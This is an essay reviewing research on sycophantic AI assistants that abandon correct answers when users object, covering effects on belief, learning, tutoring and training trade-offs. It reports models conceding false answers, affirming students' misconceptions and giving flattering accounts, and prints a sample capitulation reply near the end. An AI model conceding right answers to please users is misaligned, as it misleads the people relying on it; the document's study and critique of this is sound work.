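The AI advisers broke their instructions and conceded in 4.0% of conversations. Nearly all of those that conceded had been defending a false answer, and only one concession came in the 1,467 conversations where the AI argued for the truth. Among people whose adviser had disagreed with them, 8% adopted its assigned answer when it conceded, compared with 71% when it didn't.

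In these experiments, a concession was excellent evidence that the AI had been wrong, because the AI had firm instructions to defend its answer and usually gave way only when the answer was hard to defend. People responded sensibly to these concessions, but someone used to such an adviser would be badly prepared for an assistant that also abandons right answers.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

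If an assistant says Venus and then Mercury, a user might reasonably decide that they don't know which is right and look it up. In experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, AI advice made people less likely to acknowledge that they didn't know. Participants were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and the table shows how often they declined to answer. In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining.

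| Experiment | People | No AI | AI | No AI, with money | AI, with money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1a | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 853 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

In the first four experiments, participants chose whether to ask the AI. In the last, its answer appeared automatically, with much the same result.

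In experiment 2, financial incentives reduced the average number of questions on which participants consulted the AI from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six, and raised their accuracy with AI available from 10% to 17%. They would still have done better to decline. The averages imply that participants with AI lost about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with 8 cents for those without it.

Without money at stake, confidence averaged 30 out of 100 for participants without AI and 76 for those with it. People who declined to answer explain little of this gap. Even if they had all rated their confidence at zero, the other participants without AI would have averaged only about 36.

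This makes it harder for users to judge an assistant by whether it agrees with answers they are confident about, because their confidence may have come from the assistant. If an earlier false concession made someone sure about Mercury, they would think the assistant's later agreement matched their own knowledge, when the assistant is only repeating itself.

Marcoccia and colleagues used one kind of question, the AI's advice was nearly always wrong, and the AI didn't respond to objections. They point out that people might behave differently with an AI that is usually right. Their results support a narrower worry, that users will settle on whatever answer the assistant gives last when they should stay unsure.

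### What would expose a false concession?

Users can discover a false concession from later feedback if they compare that feedback with both of the assistant's answers. A student who loses a mark for writing "Mercury" learns that the assistant's final answer was wrong. To learn that the assistant gave in, the student also has to remember that it first said "Venus", or reread the chat.

Otherwise the student may think the assistant didn't know the answer. Participants in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues knew that the unhelpful adviser was usually wrong but couldn't tell why. They rated honest error and deliberate misdirection almost equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. Users may also blame themselves, as some did in a debugging task in *Invisible Saboteurs*.

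Users can find out faster by objecting to an answer they know is right. In the earlier Bayesian example, the firm assistant concedes to 5% of wrong objections and the pliable one to 40%. If the user thinks the two types are equally likely, a concession in this test raises the probability that the assistant is pliable from 50% to 89%. An ordinary concession, where the user doesn't know who is right, raised it to only 73%.

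Passing the test once proves much less. It lowers the chance that the assistant is pliable only to 39%, and it takes five passes in a row to lower it to about 9%. Users should test with questions like the ones they need answered, since concession rates vary widely by subject. They should argue for a specific wrong answer, which draws more concessions than just asking "Are you sure?". They should also object to some answers they know are wrong, to check that the assistant accepts corrections.

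Checking a second source works when the user doesn't know the answer, as long as the user's belief doesn't influence the source. An encyclopedia is suitable. So is another chatbot if the user asks which planet is hottest, but asking "It's Mercury, isn't it?" may prompt it to agree as well. Even the same assistant would probably say Venus again if asked neutrally in a new conversation with no memory of the argument. Assistants with verification tools could do some of this checking themselves.

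Knowing the subject may protect users less than expected. Jones and colleagues found that people who rated themselves as more expert in a field were no harder to persuade. Those who enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade, which suggests that a habit of checking may matter more than general knowledge.

### Learning to distrust the right answers

A user who catches a false concession might start to distrust everything the assistant says, including its first answers. The first experiment by Jones and colleagues provides some evidence of such overreaction. A bad record weakened the adviser's true arguments more than its false ones, by about 28 points on the measure of how far people's confidence moved. This result is tentative (p = 0.042) because it was one of many tests and there was no clear effect on the share of people who switched.

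In the fourth experiment, two exposed errors in four conversations cut the AI's success on the last question from 90% to 55%. That reaction is sensible when an adviser is right half the time, but it would be a mistake with an assistant whose first answers are nearly always right and whose errors come from giving in.

Fogliato and colleagues found that feedback can reduce reliance even on a well-calibrated tool. In the group whose algorithm agreed with them least on the hard cases, participants who had received no feedback later matched the algorithm's predictions 76% of the time, compared with 66% for those who had received feedback. Seeing a tool's individual mistakes may therefore make people too cautious, even when they know it is reliable overall.

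None of these experiments exposed a single false concession, so we don't know how strongly one would affect trust. If users overreact, they may get fewer answers right. In the example with 100 questions, a user who keeps the assistant's first answers and ignores its concessions gets 80 right. A user who stops listening to the assistant altogether gets 70, the same as one who believes every concession. A user who distrusts the first answers but keeps arguing will object to more of the correct ones, and an assistant that gives in easily will then make more false concessions.

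## What happens to learning when a tutor accepts a student's mistake?

A student who argues an assistant out of a right answer leaves with a false belief, as any user would, but also misses the chance to learn from a correction. Research on memory suggests that students lose the most when they are sure of their mistake, because that is when a correction would have taught them the most.

### Confident mistakes are easier to correct

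In 2001, the psychologists Butterfield and Metcalfe expected to find the opposite. Strong memories usually interfere with new ones, so a mistake that someone firmly believes ought to be the hardest to replace. They asked people general-knowledge questions, had them rate how sure they were of each answer, and showed them the right answer whenever they made a mistake. In a later retest, participants wrote down three possible answers to each question and starred the one they thought was correct. The same two researchers give the results in *The correction of errors committed with high confidence* (2006), for the 23 people who had data at all three levels of confidence:

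| Confidence in the wrong answer | Gave the right answer at retest | Listed the old mistake at retest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 61% | 51% |
| Medium | 81% | 86% |
| High | 87% | 77% |

Psychologists call this the hypercorrection effect. *“A” for Effort* (2019) found the same pattern, and *Understanding the Hypercorrection Effect* (2010) found that delaying the feedback doesn't weaken it. Most of the evidence comes from trivia questions in laboratories, as *Hypercorrection of high-confidence errors in the classroom* (2018) points out, so we can be less sure that the effect holds in real lessons.

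Surprise seems to be part of the reason. In a follow-up by Butterfield and Metcalfe, students had to listen for a tone while they read each correction. They missed more tones when the correction contradicted a confident answer, which suggests that the correction had captured their attention. Later, they also tended to do better on the questions where they had missed the tone. Prior knowledge matters too, because people are usually confident about subjects they know something about, so the right answer is often familiar. Someone who insists on Mercury has heard of Venus and only needs to connect it with the question.

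An assistant that concedes to a confident student therefore withdraws a correction that the student was unusually likely to learn. The 87% probably overstates that likelihood, though. Participants in these experiments read the right answer off a screen and couldn't dispute it, whereas a student who objects has already heard the correction and rejected it. In *Memory and truth*, Metcalfe and Eich (2019) cite research showing that correcting an error depends partly on believing the feedback, and a tutor that takes its correction back gives the student a strong reason not to believe it.

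A false concession may also do damage later. People who had corrected a confident mistake usually still remembered it, and when they wrote down both answers, they nearly always starred the right one. After a false concession, a student might remember both planets, but also that the assistant settled on Mercury. Even a proper correction can wear off, as Butler, Fazio and Marsh report in *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return*.

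The effect is also mildly reassuring. If a concession makes a student surer of a mistake about Mercury, a teacher's correction the next day should be more surprising, and the student may remember it better. This only helps if someone makes the correction and the student believes it.

### When the feedback is false

Metcalfe and Eich tested what people learn from wrong feedback. Participants answered general-knowledge questions and rated their confidence, then memorised a word shown in red, which was either the right answer or a plausible wrong one. Later, the researchers asked them to recall the red word and then to give the answer they believed was true.

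In the first experiment, the red word always contradicted the student's answer. The 29 students remembered 68% of the false words that followed their right answers, but still gave the true answer to 60% of those questions at the end. The surer they had been at first, the more often they returned to the true answer. So people can remember a false statement without believing it, at least when they knew the truth beforehand.

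Students who started with a mistake were less protected from false feedback. In the third and fourth experiments, the researchers responded to some mistakes with the right answer and to others with a different wrong answer. Students who had seen the right answer gave it at the end 56% of the time in the third experiment and 42% in the fourth. Those who had seen another wrong answer gave the right one only 2% and 3% of the time. These experiments had no group without feedback, so the false feedback may have done harm or simply taught nothing. Students who had been confident in their mistakes also remembered the feedback better, whether it was true or false.

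In a false concession, the assistant confirms the student's own wrong answer, so only its supporting explanation is new. A confident student might remember that explanation well, as confident participants in Metcalfe and Eich's study remembered the false words, or might hardly notice it because it isn't surprising. Metcalfe and Eich also asked participants to memorise the words, not to treat them as a tutor's considered view.

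### Debugging with an agreeable chatbot

The experiment in *Invisible Saboteurs* comes closer to a tutor accepting a student's mistake. Twenty-four undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning tried to repair two programs, one that predicted people's incomes and one that predicted the quality of wines. The researchers had planted four conceptual errors in each. Every student repaired one program with a sycophantic chatbot and the other with a less sycophantic one. The researchers varied the order and which chatbot went with which program.

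Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. For each chatbot, a second model with access to the solutions read the student's question and listed the beliefs and misconceptions it seemed to reveal. The chatbot received this list but not the solutions. The researchers told the sycophantic chatbot to affirm the student's beliefs even when they were flawed, and never to correct the student or hint at a better idea. They gave the other chatbot no such instructions, and the list alone made it more likely to correct students. When a question contained no misconception, the two chatbots were about equally accurate.

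Before each chat, students wrote down what they thought was wrong with the program and rated 12 statements about it from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). They worked with the chatbot for 10 to 15 minutes and then rated the statements again.

| Outcome | Sycophantic chatbot | Less sycophantic chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the possible improvement that students achieved | 4.8% | 49.3% |
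| Share of work spent in overreliance | 47.4% | 3% |
| Beliefs that were wrong before the chat | No significant change | Significantly more accurate |

The researchers measured improvement with the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases. When students used the sycophantic chatbot, their programs were not significantly better than the broken versions they started with.

The researchers divided each student's work into stretches, each with a single goal, and counted a stretch as overreliance if the student made a conceptually wrong change to the code on the chatbot's advice. The paper's methods describe the overreliance figures, 47.4% and 3%, as shares of time, although a summary diagram labels them as shares of interactions. The 47.4% is not the share of the chatbot's replies that misled someone.

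Students brought misconceptions to both chatbots at about the same rate and acted on the advice about equally often. They went wrong with the sycophantic chatbot because its advice was worse, not because they trusted it more. One student asked about a mistaken idea, received irrelevant code implementing it, and spent several turns trying to make the code run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said afterwards.

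The chatbots differed less in their effect on students' beliefs than in their effect on the programs. When the researchers weighted each belief by confidence, the less sycophantic chatbot made students' beliefs more accurate and the sycophantic one didn't. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the two. With the sycophantic chatbot, students' wrong beliefs neither improved nor worsened significantly on average, although the paper describes that chatbot as reinforcing misconceptions. It seems more likely that the chatbot failed to correct mistakes than that it strengthened them, which is also what we would expect from the memory research.

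Most students didn't notice the problem. They rated the two chatbots about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment, and thought they had learned about as much from each. In interviews, 12 of the 24 said they had noticed no difference, and another five mentioned only things like tone or formatting. Together, these 17 students are the 71% in the paper's summary. But students did notice some of the consequences. They rated the less sycophantic chatbot higher for suggesting alternative ideas, and thought their program had improved more with it. They had only about 15 minutes with each chatbot, so more of them might have noticed the problem with longer use.

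A correction doesn't always work, either. One student told the less sycophantic chatbot that the income program couldn't be overfitting (learning quirks of the training data that don't hold elsewhere). The chatbot said it was, but the student ignored the advice, left the error in place and rated the chatbot as unreliable.

This experiment tests what happens when a chatbot endorses a student's mistake, not when it gives the right diagnosis and then withdraws it. The results probably exaggerate the difference between everyday chatbots, because one of these was instructed never to correct anyone and the other was given a list of the student's misconceptions. The researchers also encouraged students to state their own theories, which gave the sycophantic chatbot more mistakes to agree with. The sample of 24 students from one university was enough to detect a large effect but not to measure it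 precisely, and the gains in performance varied enormously from student to student.

The experiment had no delayed test, which is its biggest gap on learning. Students took the second quiz right after the chat, and it covered the program they had just worked on. The quiz therefore can't show whether they would have been better at repairing a different program a week later, without a chatbot.

### How often tutors give way to students

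Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested something much closer to a false concession, but with simulated students. They wrote 360 scenarios in six subjects, each built around a common misconception. The student states the misconception and the tutor replies. The student then presses the point in one of three ways, and judges score the tutor's second reply. The 4,529 scored replies came from two models, and both gave way about 14% of the time overall:

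| How the student pressed the point | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invoked an advanced or unusual context | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Cited notes or other course material | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asked the tutor to spare their feelings | 18.1% | 8.9% |

In one conversation, a student claimed that a minimum wage never causes unemployment. GPT-5.2 explained that, in the standard model, a minimum wage set above the market level can leave some workers without jobs. When the student replied that their notes said a minimum wage had no effect on employment, GPT-5.2 told them that this was the correct answer for the purposes of their course. Claude, in the same position, acknowledged that some studies support the notes but kept to what the standard model predicts. Economists disagree about how minimum wages affect employment, so this mistake is less clear-cut than the one about Mercury,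 but GPT-5.2 changed its answer because of the notes, not because of that disagreement.

When students cited notes or appealed to feelings, GPT-5.2 conceded in 16% to 20% of conversations, whether the student sounded tentative or certain. The students with the most to gain from a correction therefore missed out on one about as often as the rest.

The 14% is a rough figure. Two AI judges scored every reply, and GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own when it acted as a judge. Kasneci and Kasneci settled the judges' 530 disagreements themselves and counted 520 as concessions. They also checked 98 usable replies on which the judges had agreed, and found ten concessions that both had missed. If the judges missed concessions at that rate throughout, the true figure would be about 23%. On the other hand, the judges scored only the second reply, so some of the tutors counted as conceding may never have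 clearly corrected the student before that.

Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, measured how much a student's suggestion changes a model's first answer. Five OpenAI models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a short suggestion added, such as "Is it" followed by one of the options. The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, got 68% right with no suggestion. Its accuracy rose by up to 15 percentage points when the student mentioned the right answer and fell by up to 15 when the student mentioned a wrong one. GPT-4o's accuracy differed by about 8 points between right and wrong suggestions. The models had no earlier answer to abandon, and all five are now old.

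Neither study included students. Both measured how often a model would fail to correct someone, and Kasneci and Kasneci say they haven't shown any harm to learning.

### What students learn from tutors that don't give way

Evidence about what students learn from AI tutors is scarce in general. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies published up to the end of August 2026. Of these, 77 assessed the quality of the teaching in some way, but only ten measured learning in people. Just one tested whether students could apply what they had learned to something new or remember it later, and it was still the only one among the 34 studies that reported some effect on learners or their tasks. Many of the 88 never set out to measure learning, so these counts aren't a failure rate. Adak and colleagues conclude that AI tutors can improve learning under some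 conditions, and warn that immediate success and lasting learning don't always go together.

A recent experiment shows what a tutor can achieve by working through a mistake. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, recruited 400 American adults who had failed to write an equation for a fence beside a river. All of them practised on three similar problems. After each attempt, people in one group chatted with an AI tutor that withheld the answer and asked guiding questions, and gave the answer only if they hadn't found it after six replies. The other groups saw the correct equation, with or without an explanation. A test followed immediately:

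| Feedback after each attempt | Score on skills they had practised | Practice time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct equation only | 41% | 6.8 minutes |
| Equation and a standard explanation | 48% | 6.8 minutes |
| The same, plus an explanation of the person's own error | 42% | 7.3 minutes |
| Guided correction | 54% | 13.3 minutes |

The tutor led people to the right equation after 131 of their 206 errors (64%). They scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the two groups that got explanations, a difference that was only just significant (p = 0.048). They did no better on a question like the one about the river, or on a harder one that combined several skills. Guided correction took nearly twice as long, so the other groups might have caught up if they had spent the extra time on more problems.

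No tutor in this experiment accepted a wrong answer, so it can't show how a concession affects learning. It does suggest that the choice between firm ways of correcting someone matters only moderately. Even people who saw only the correct equation went from an average of 15% on the river problem to 66% on a similar one, although part of that rise may come from practice alone. An assistant that makes a false concession withdraws even the correct answer.

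People also seem to tolerate a tutor that doesn't accept their mistakes. Those who received guided correction found the session more interesting, less frustrating and less draining than those who read explanations did. Teachers sometimes soften a correction for fear that a discouraged student will give up, and Kasneci and Kasneci accept that this can be reasonable. But this tutor was encouraging throughout without having to call a wrong equation right.

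Many mistakes never reach a tutor. Asher and colleagues describe a two-year trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 middle schools. Students engaged with it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made errors. However often the tutor made false concessions, they would affect only a small share of students' mistakes in schools like these.

### Who loses most

Weaker students receive more false concessions even from an assistant that treats everyone alike. Suppose two students each answer 100 two-choice questions, one getting 90 right and the other 60. An assistant gets 90 right, independently of both, and concedes to 95% of right objections and 40% of wrong ones. Each student objects whenever the assistant disagrees:

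| | Stronger student | Weaker student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right objections | 9 | 6 |
| Wrong objections | 9 | 36 |
| False concessions | About 4 | About 14 |
| Share of concessions that are deserved | 70% | 28% |

The weaker student gets about four times as many false concessions and is wrong in most of the arguments they win. Weaker students may object less often in real life, which would narrow the gap.

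Arvin also argues that sycophantic models are unfair because they help students who already know the material and mislead those who don't. The claim about harm is more convincing than the claim about help, since a student who suggests the right answer gains only some confidence when the model agrees, while a student who suggests a wrong answer misses a correction they needed. Arvin adds that OpenAI sometimes gave non-paying users its smaller models, which follow suggestions most.

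Experience with chatbots may partly protect users. In the debugging experiment, the estimates imply that the sycophantic chatbot left infrequent AI users about 22 points worse off on the belief scale, but frequent users only about 4. The statistical model had no separate term for how well frequent users did in general, so part of this difference may not be due to sycophancy. Since every participant was a novice, the experiment can't show whether experts would have done better.

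Students who have stopped asking anyone else are probably at greater risk, because they may not learn of a mistake until the exam, if at all. One participant in the debugging study no longer talked to professors or teaching assistants, and assumed that "if I'm wrong, the [chatbot] should correct me". A student who also sees a teacher may be corrected a day late, and the research on hypercorrection suggests that a late correction can still work.

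### When arguing for a wrong answer helps

Students can still benefit from voicing their mistakes. In the hypercorrection experiments, people committed to an answer before they saw the right one, and their confidence in a wrong answer made the correction memorable. Defending a mistake also shows a tutor where the reasoning went wrong, which the answer alone may not.

In one conversation that Asher and colleagues recorded, the problem was to fence a rectangular yard with 500 feet of fencing, leaving a ten-foot gap for a gate in one of the sides of length x. The participant wrote x + 2y = 500, which leaves out one side. The tutor asked for the equation without a gate, and the participant correctly gave 2x + 2y = 500. When the tutor asked about the gate, the participant went back to the original mistake, arguing that the side with the gate needed no fence.

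An assistant inclined to please could have conceded once the participant gave a reason for leaving out the side. The tutor instead praised the thinking and asked whether the gate took up the entire side or just ten feet of it. The participant then wrote 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. Without the participant's explanation, the tutor could only have guessed why the side was missing.

This worked partly because the participant knew enough to see the problem once the tutor pointed to it. Guided questions failed to resolve 36% of errors, and Asher and colleagues expect them to fail more often with students who lack the basics. Among people who had the guided tutor, scores on the practised skills were 0.41 standard deviations higher for each error they resolved rather than left unresolved. This is only a correlation, and people who resolved more errors may have been quicker learners to begin with.

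Arguing can also entrench a mistake. Falk and Zimmermann found that committing to an answer can make people less responsive to new information. Whether this outweighs the benefits presumably depends on how the argument ends.

If delayed feedback works as well for a dispute as it does for trivia questions, a tutor can let a student develop a wrong idea for several turns and test it against the facts. It could ask the student who thinks Mercury is the hottest planet what else, besides distance from the Sun, might affect a planet's temperature. The student would still be wrong at that point, but the tutor could ask this without repeating the answer or telling them they were right, and they could still work out that the answer is Venus.

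## How should an assistant answer a wrong objection?

An assistant that receives an objection can make two mistakes: it can give up a right answer or refuse a valid correction. It rarely knows for certain who is right, so the best policy depends on how likely the user is to be right and what each mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that the user is right, R the cost of refusing a valid correction, and F the cost of a false concession. Conceding has the lower expected cost when

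p × R > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + R)

If giving up a right answer is as bad as keeping a wrong one, the assistant should concede only when the user is more likely right than wrong. In the earlier worked example, 420 users objected to the assistant's answer and 60 of them, or 14%, were right. An assistant that answered Venus should therefore keep its answer unless it learns something new.

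How readily the assistant should give way also depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be. Suppose the assistant says that a wild mushroom is edible and the user insists that it is poisonous. If a poisoning is 99 times as bad as a wasted mushroom, the assistant should give way when there is more than a 1% chance that the user is right. If the assistant says the mushroom is poisonous and the user insists that it is edible, the assistant should give way only when that chance is above 99%. Giving way needn't mean adopting the user's answer. The assistant can advise against eating the mushroom without claiming to know what it is.

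### The case for giving way

Users often have information that an assistant lacks, such as what is in their own files or what happened this morning. In *AI’s peer pressure problem in persuasion* (2026), an article from the Singaporean research agency A*STAR, the scientist Nancy Chen mentions chatbots that refused to back down about what year it was. An assistant that is wrong and doesn't change its answer also misleads people, as the always-wrong assistant did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

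Designers worried early on about assistants being too stubborn. *A Case Study in Engineering a Conversational Programming Assistant's Persona* (Ross, Muller and colleagues, 2023) describes Socrates, an IBM prototype that ran on a model trained on computer code. In informal tests, Socrates stated wrong answers as facts and sometimes wouldn't revise them when users raised legitimate objections. The researchers added the word "humble" to its instructions and rewrote its sample answers to sound less certain, with phrases such as "I will give it a try". This made Socrates easier to correct. The paper doesn't report whether Socrates also became more likely to abandon right answers when users objected, which is the obvious risk of telling a model to be humble about everything.

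An assistant could limit that danger by deferring only to users who seem to be experts. A coding assistant has good reason to listen to a program's author, who may know about parts of it that the assistant can't see. The argument for deferring is much weaker when the assistant can check the answer itself, as it can with a sum, and a real expert can usually give a reason that the assistant can test. If the assistant judges expertise by how educated users sound, it could also dismiss valid corrections from people who write less formally.

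### The case for holding firm

The more accurate an assistant is, the less weight it should give to an objection that comes without reasons or evidence. If the assistant in the worked example were right 99% of the time instead of 90%, it would disagree with 6 users who were right and 396 who were wrong, so only 1.5% of the objections would be valid. The assistant also learns little from a user saying the answer is Mercury, because that mistake is common.

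Holding firm can be worthwhile because people sometimes change their minds, even about beliefs they hold strongly. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then had an AI argue against it. In the first of two experiments, participants' confidence in the theory fell from 80.5% to 69.6% after the standard conversation. Even among those who called the theory very important to their view of the world, confidence fell by about 8 points across the versions that used evidence. Neither presenting the conversation as a debate nor telling people that the AI would try to change their minds detectably weakened the effect.

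So contradiction can work even though people often see a disagreeing chatbot as biased. It usually works only partly. Of those who initially leaned towards the theory, 16.5% ended up leaning against it. A conspiracy theory is probably harder to give up than a mistake about planets, but these participants had not already heard and rejected the AI's answer.

### Can training reduce both mistakes?

Training can teach an assistant to resist wrong objections, but training it only to resist makes it refuse valid corrections as well. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) gave nine models multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and safety. They then argued with each model for three turns, for the right answer if the model had been wrong and for a wrong answer if it had been right. GPT-4o was easier to persuade about knowledge than about safety, whether or not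 the argument was correct. It accepted 85% of valid corrections on knowledge questions but only 26% on safety questions, and it abandoned 51% of its right answers about knowledge but only 12% of those about safety.

The researchers then trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, in two ways. One version learned only to refute misleading arguments, and the other also learned to accept valid ones. The last column divides the first rate by the second, which gives the diagnosticity of a concession:

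| Questions and training | Valid corrections accepted | Right answers abandoned | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge, no extra training | 98.7% | 96.7% | 1.0 |
| Knowledge, resist only | 14.4% | 6.6% | 2.2 |
| Knowledge, resist and accept | 89.4% | 73.5% | 1.2 |
| Safety, no extra training | 71.7% | 94.2% | 0.8 |
| Safety, resist only | 1.2% | 0.7% | 1.8 |
| Safety, resist and accept | 70.3% | 14.0% | 5.0 |

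The model trained only to resist made the fewest false concessions, but on safety questions it accepted almost no corrections. Training on both kinds of argument worked very well for safety. On knowledge questions, which are closer to the one about planets, the model trained on both still gave up nearly three-quarters of its right answers. The test arguments came from the same process as the training arguments, so the model might do worse with real users.

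Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found a similar trade-off in four small open models. A simulated user either pressed a wrong answer without support or supplied a note with evidence for the right one. On a set of fact-checking questions, training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure reduced how often it changed its answer without evidence by 33 percentage points, but it also reduced the share of mistakes it corrected when shown evidence by about 50 points. Training models both to resist pressure and to accept evidence improved both in only 9 of 16 combinations of model and question set.

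Before any training, models also used the same note less often when it began with "I think". Presenting the evidence as the user's own claim lowered the average correction rate by 7 to 15 points, depending on the model. A user who is right may therefore get better results by pasting in the source than by paraphrasing it.

Instructions to be less sycophantic have similar side effects in frontier models. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, these instructions made models less likely to accept a user's claim, but also less likely to accept the same claim from a credible source. The two effects were closely correlated (0.87). Models also followed a user's false claim about as often when told that only a private grader would see the answer. This suggests that they give too much weight to any claim in the conversation, and that a tendency to please the user is at most part of the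 problem.

A more promising remedy is to have the model work through the question again before it replies. When Lee allowed longer replies, the share of wrong answers that small models corrected rose by 6 to 31 points, while the share of right answers they abandoned changed by between −0.4 and +5.2 points. Telling one of the models not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect. As noted earlier, two recent models adopted no wrong answers on reasoning questions when set to maximum reasoning, which also suggests that more reasoning helps. Nobody tested any of these changes on human users, so the results show how to make false concessions rarer but not how that would affect what people believe.

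### Can an assistant be warm without conceding?

An assistant can disagree kindly, but training a model to sound kind can make it agree more. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote replies from real conversations in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same, and trained five models on them. The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The gap grew to 11 points when the user added a false belief, such as thinking that London is the capital of France, and to 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion.

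Three of the models, when trained on cold, direct versions of the same replies, did about as well as the originals or better, so training itself was not the cause. The warm models did about as well as before on most standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm had weaker and less consistent effects than training it to be warm.

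Users in these tests stated their false beliefs at the start, so the models endorsed them without having first given a right answer. But a model that endorses more false beliefs at the start will probably also give in more when someone objects. Developers who change an assistant's tone should therefore retest how it handles both right and wrong objections.

It is less clear that warmth makes a firm reply more persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) gave 407 people in the UK a fictional case in which experts recommended setting money aside for the risks of a flood barrier. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. The assistant was either warm, with praise and emojis, or neutral. It also either explained its points through the participant's job or hobbies, which the researchers call contextualisation, or did not.

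The plain assistant, neutral and untailored, reduced participants' confidence in the experts most. Warmth alone and contextualisation alone each weakened that effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, but the assistant that used both was about as persuasive as the plain one. Neither feature detectably changed participants' trust in the assistant or their decisions. In every group, more than half of those who had first approved the budget later rejected it.

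The result gives no reason to add "Great question!" to a correction, but it is weak evidence that praise does harm. The separate effects of warmth and contextualisation were no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the replies' length and readability. The case also had no right answer, and the assistant was contradicting experts rather than the participant. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues did concern people's own conduct, and there a warmer tone made no significant difference to how right people felt, so the best reason to be polite may be that people deserve it.

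### Do verification tools help?

Tools for checking an assistant's answers may help people who use them, but many people don't. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people put a question to an AI health assistant that gave false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button to check the answer, some could choose to click it, and some had none of these. People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. According to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, the warning alone didn't help. Trust fell only among people who clicked to verify, and nearly half clicked when it was optional.

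People who chose to click may already have been more suspicious, so the results from the group required to click deserve more weight. The assistant was also wrong for every participant, so the experiment can't show whether checking makes people better at telling right answers from wrong ones or just more doubtful. It mainly measured how credible people found the information, not what they did afterwards.

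*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) measured whether people actually checked a chatbot's answers. Its 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that was right on three of them. They could search the web at any time, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Checking was mostly a personal habit, since 82 people consulted non-AI sources on every question and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check.

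Visiting more of these sources didn't predict more right answers, perhaps because the researchers picked questions on which online sources conflict. If so, checking an encyclopedia should help more with a question like which planet is hottest, on which sources agree. Consulting other AI tools predicted accuracy overall, but the link was not statistically significant when the chatbot was wrong. Consulting a second AI may therefore have reassured people about right answers more than it exposed wrong ones. Participants chose whether to search, so none of these links shows cause and effect.

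The researchers did assign the chatbot's manner at random. When the chatbot was wrong, people with a warm one had about twice the odds of choosing its answer as people with a neutral one. Warmth may also have increased agreement with right answers, though that result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). In this experiment, unlike the flood-barrier one, warmth changed how much people relied on the chatbot, perhaps because they were looking for facts they didn't know.

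Links to sources, like optional buttons, depend on users choosing to click them. Jaidka and Cai (2026), in *Why we believe chatbots*, cite a study of 900 American adults, who clicked on a source in an AI-generated search summary in only 1% of visits. They argue that the users most likely to misjudge a chatbot are the least likely to use such features. An assistant correcting a user should therefore put the main reason in its reply and use the link as support.

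### Reasons do more than manner

Giving reasons is the remedy with the clearest evidence that it can correct a false belief. In one version of the conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, the AI still said the theory was false but had instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. Confidence in the theory fell by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version. Making the AI's replies about half as long didn't detectably weaken the effect.

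In their second experiment, a single tailored message reduced confidence by 11.8 points and a full conversation by 14.6, while a chat about something else reduced it by 1.4. After subtracting that 1.4 from both, the single message had about 79% of the conversation's effect. Wu and colleagues found that more detailed messages changed beliefs more, but that overconfident wording made people less likely to change sides.

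Changing who delivers a correction may affect only ratings. This happened in Sen and Lee's experiment when the chatbot Drew corrected its own health myth. An assistant could therefore become better liked without correcting anyone more effectively.

### Three replies to the same objection

The assistant could answer the objection about Mercury in any of these ways:

- *Capitulation:* "You're right, I apologise for the confusion. Mercury is the hottest planet because it is closest to the Sun."
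- *Bare repetition:* "No, the hottest planet is Venus."
- *Reasoned reply:* "It's still Venus. Mercury gets more sunlight, but it has almost no atmosphere to hold the heat, so its night side falls to about −180°C. Venus stays at around 465°C day and night because its thick carbon dioxide atmosphere traps heat. NASA lists temperatures for both planets. If you have measurements that show Mercury is hotter, send them and I'll compare them."

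Giving in would probably leave the user more confident in Mercury than either of the other replies would, because it agrees with the user and adds a one-sided explanation. The user may also like the assistant at least as much, unless they find out the truth or notice that it gave in without a good reason.

Repeating the answer without explanation would probably correct a few people. One-line messages persuaded about one student in six in the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, but this user has already rejected the answer "Venus". The reply also doesn't address the user's argument about distance from the Sun, so the assistant is likely to seem stubborn and the reply is likely to get the worst ratings of the three.

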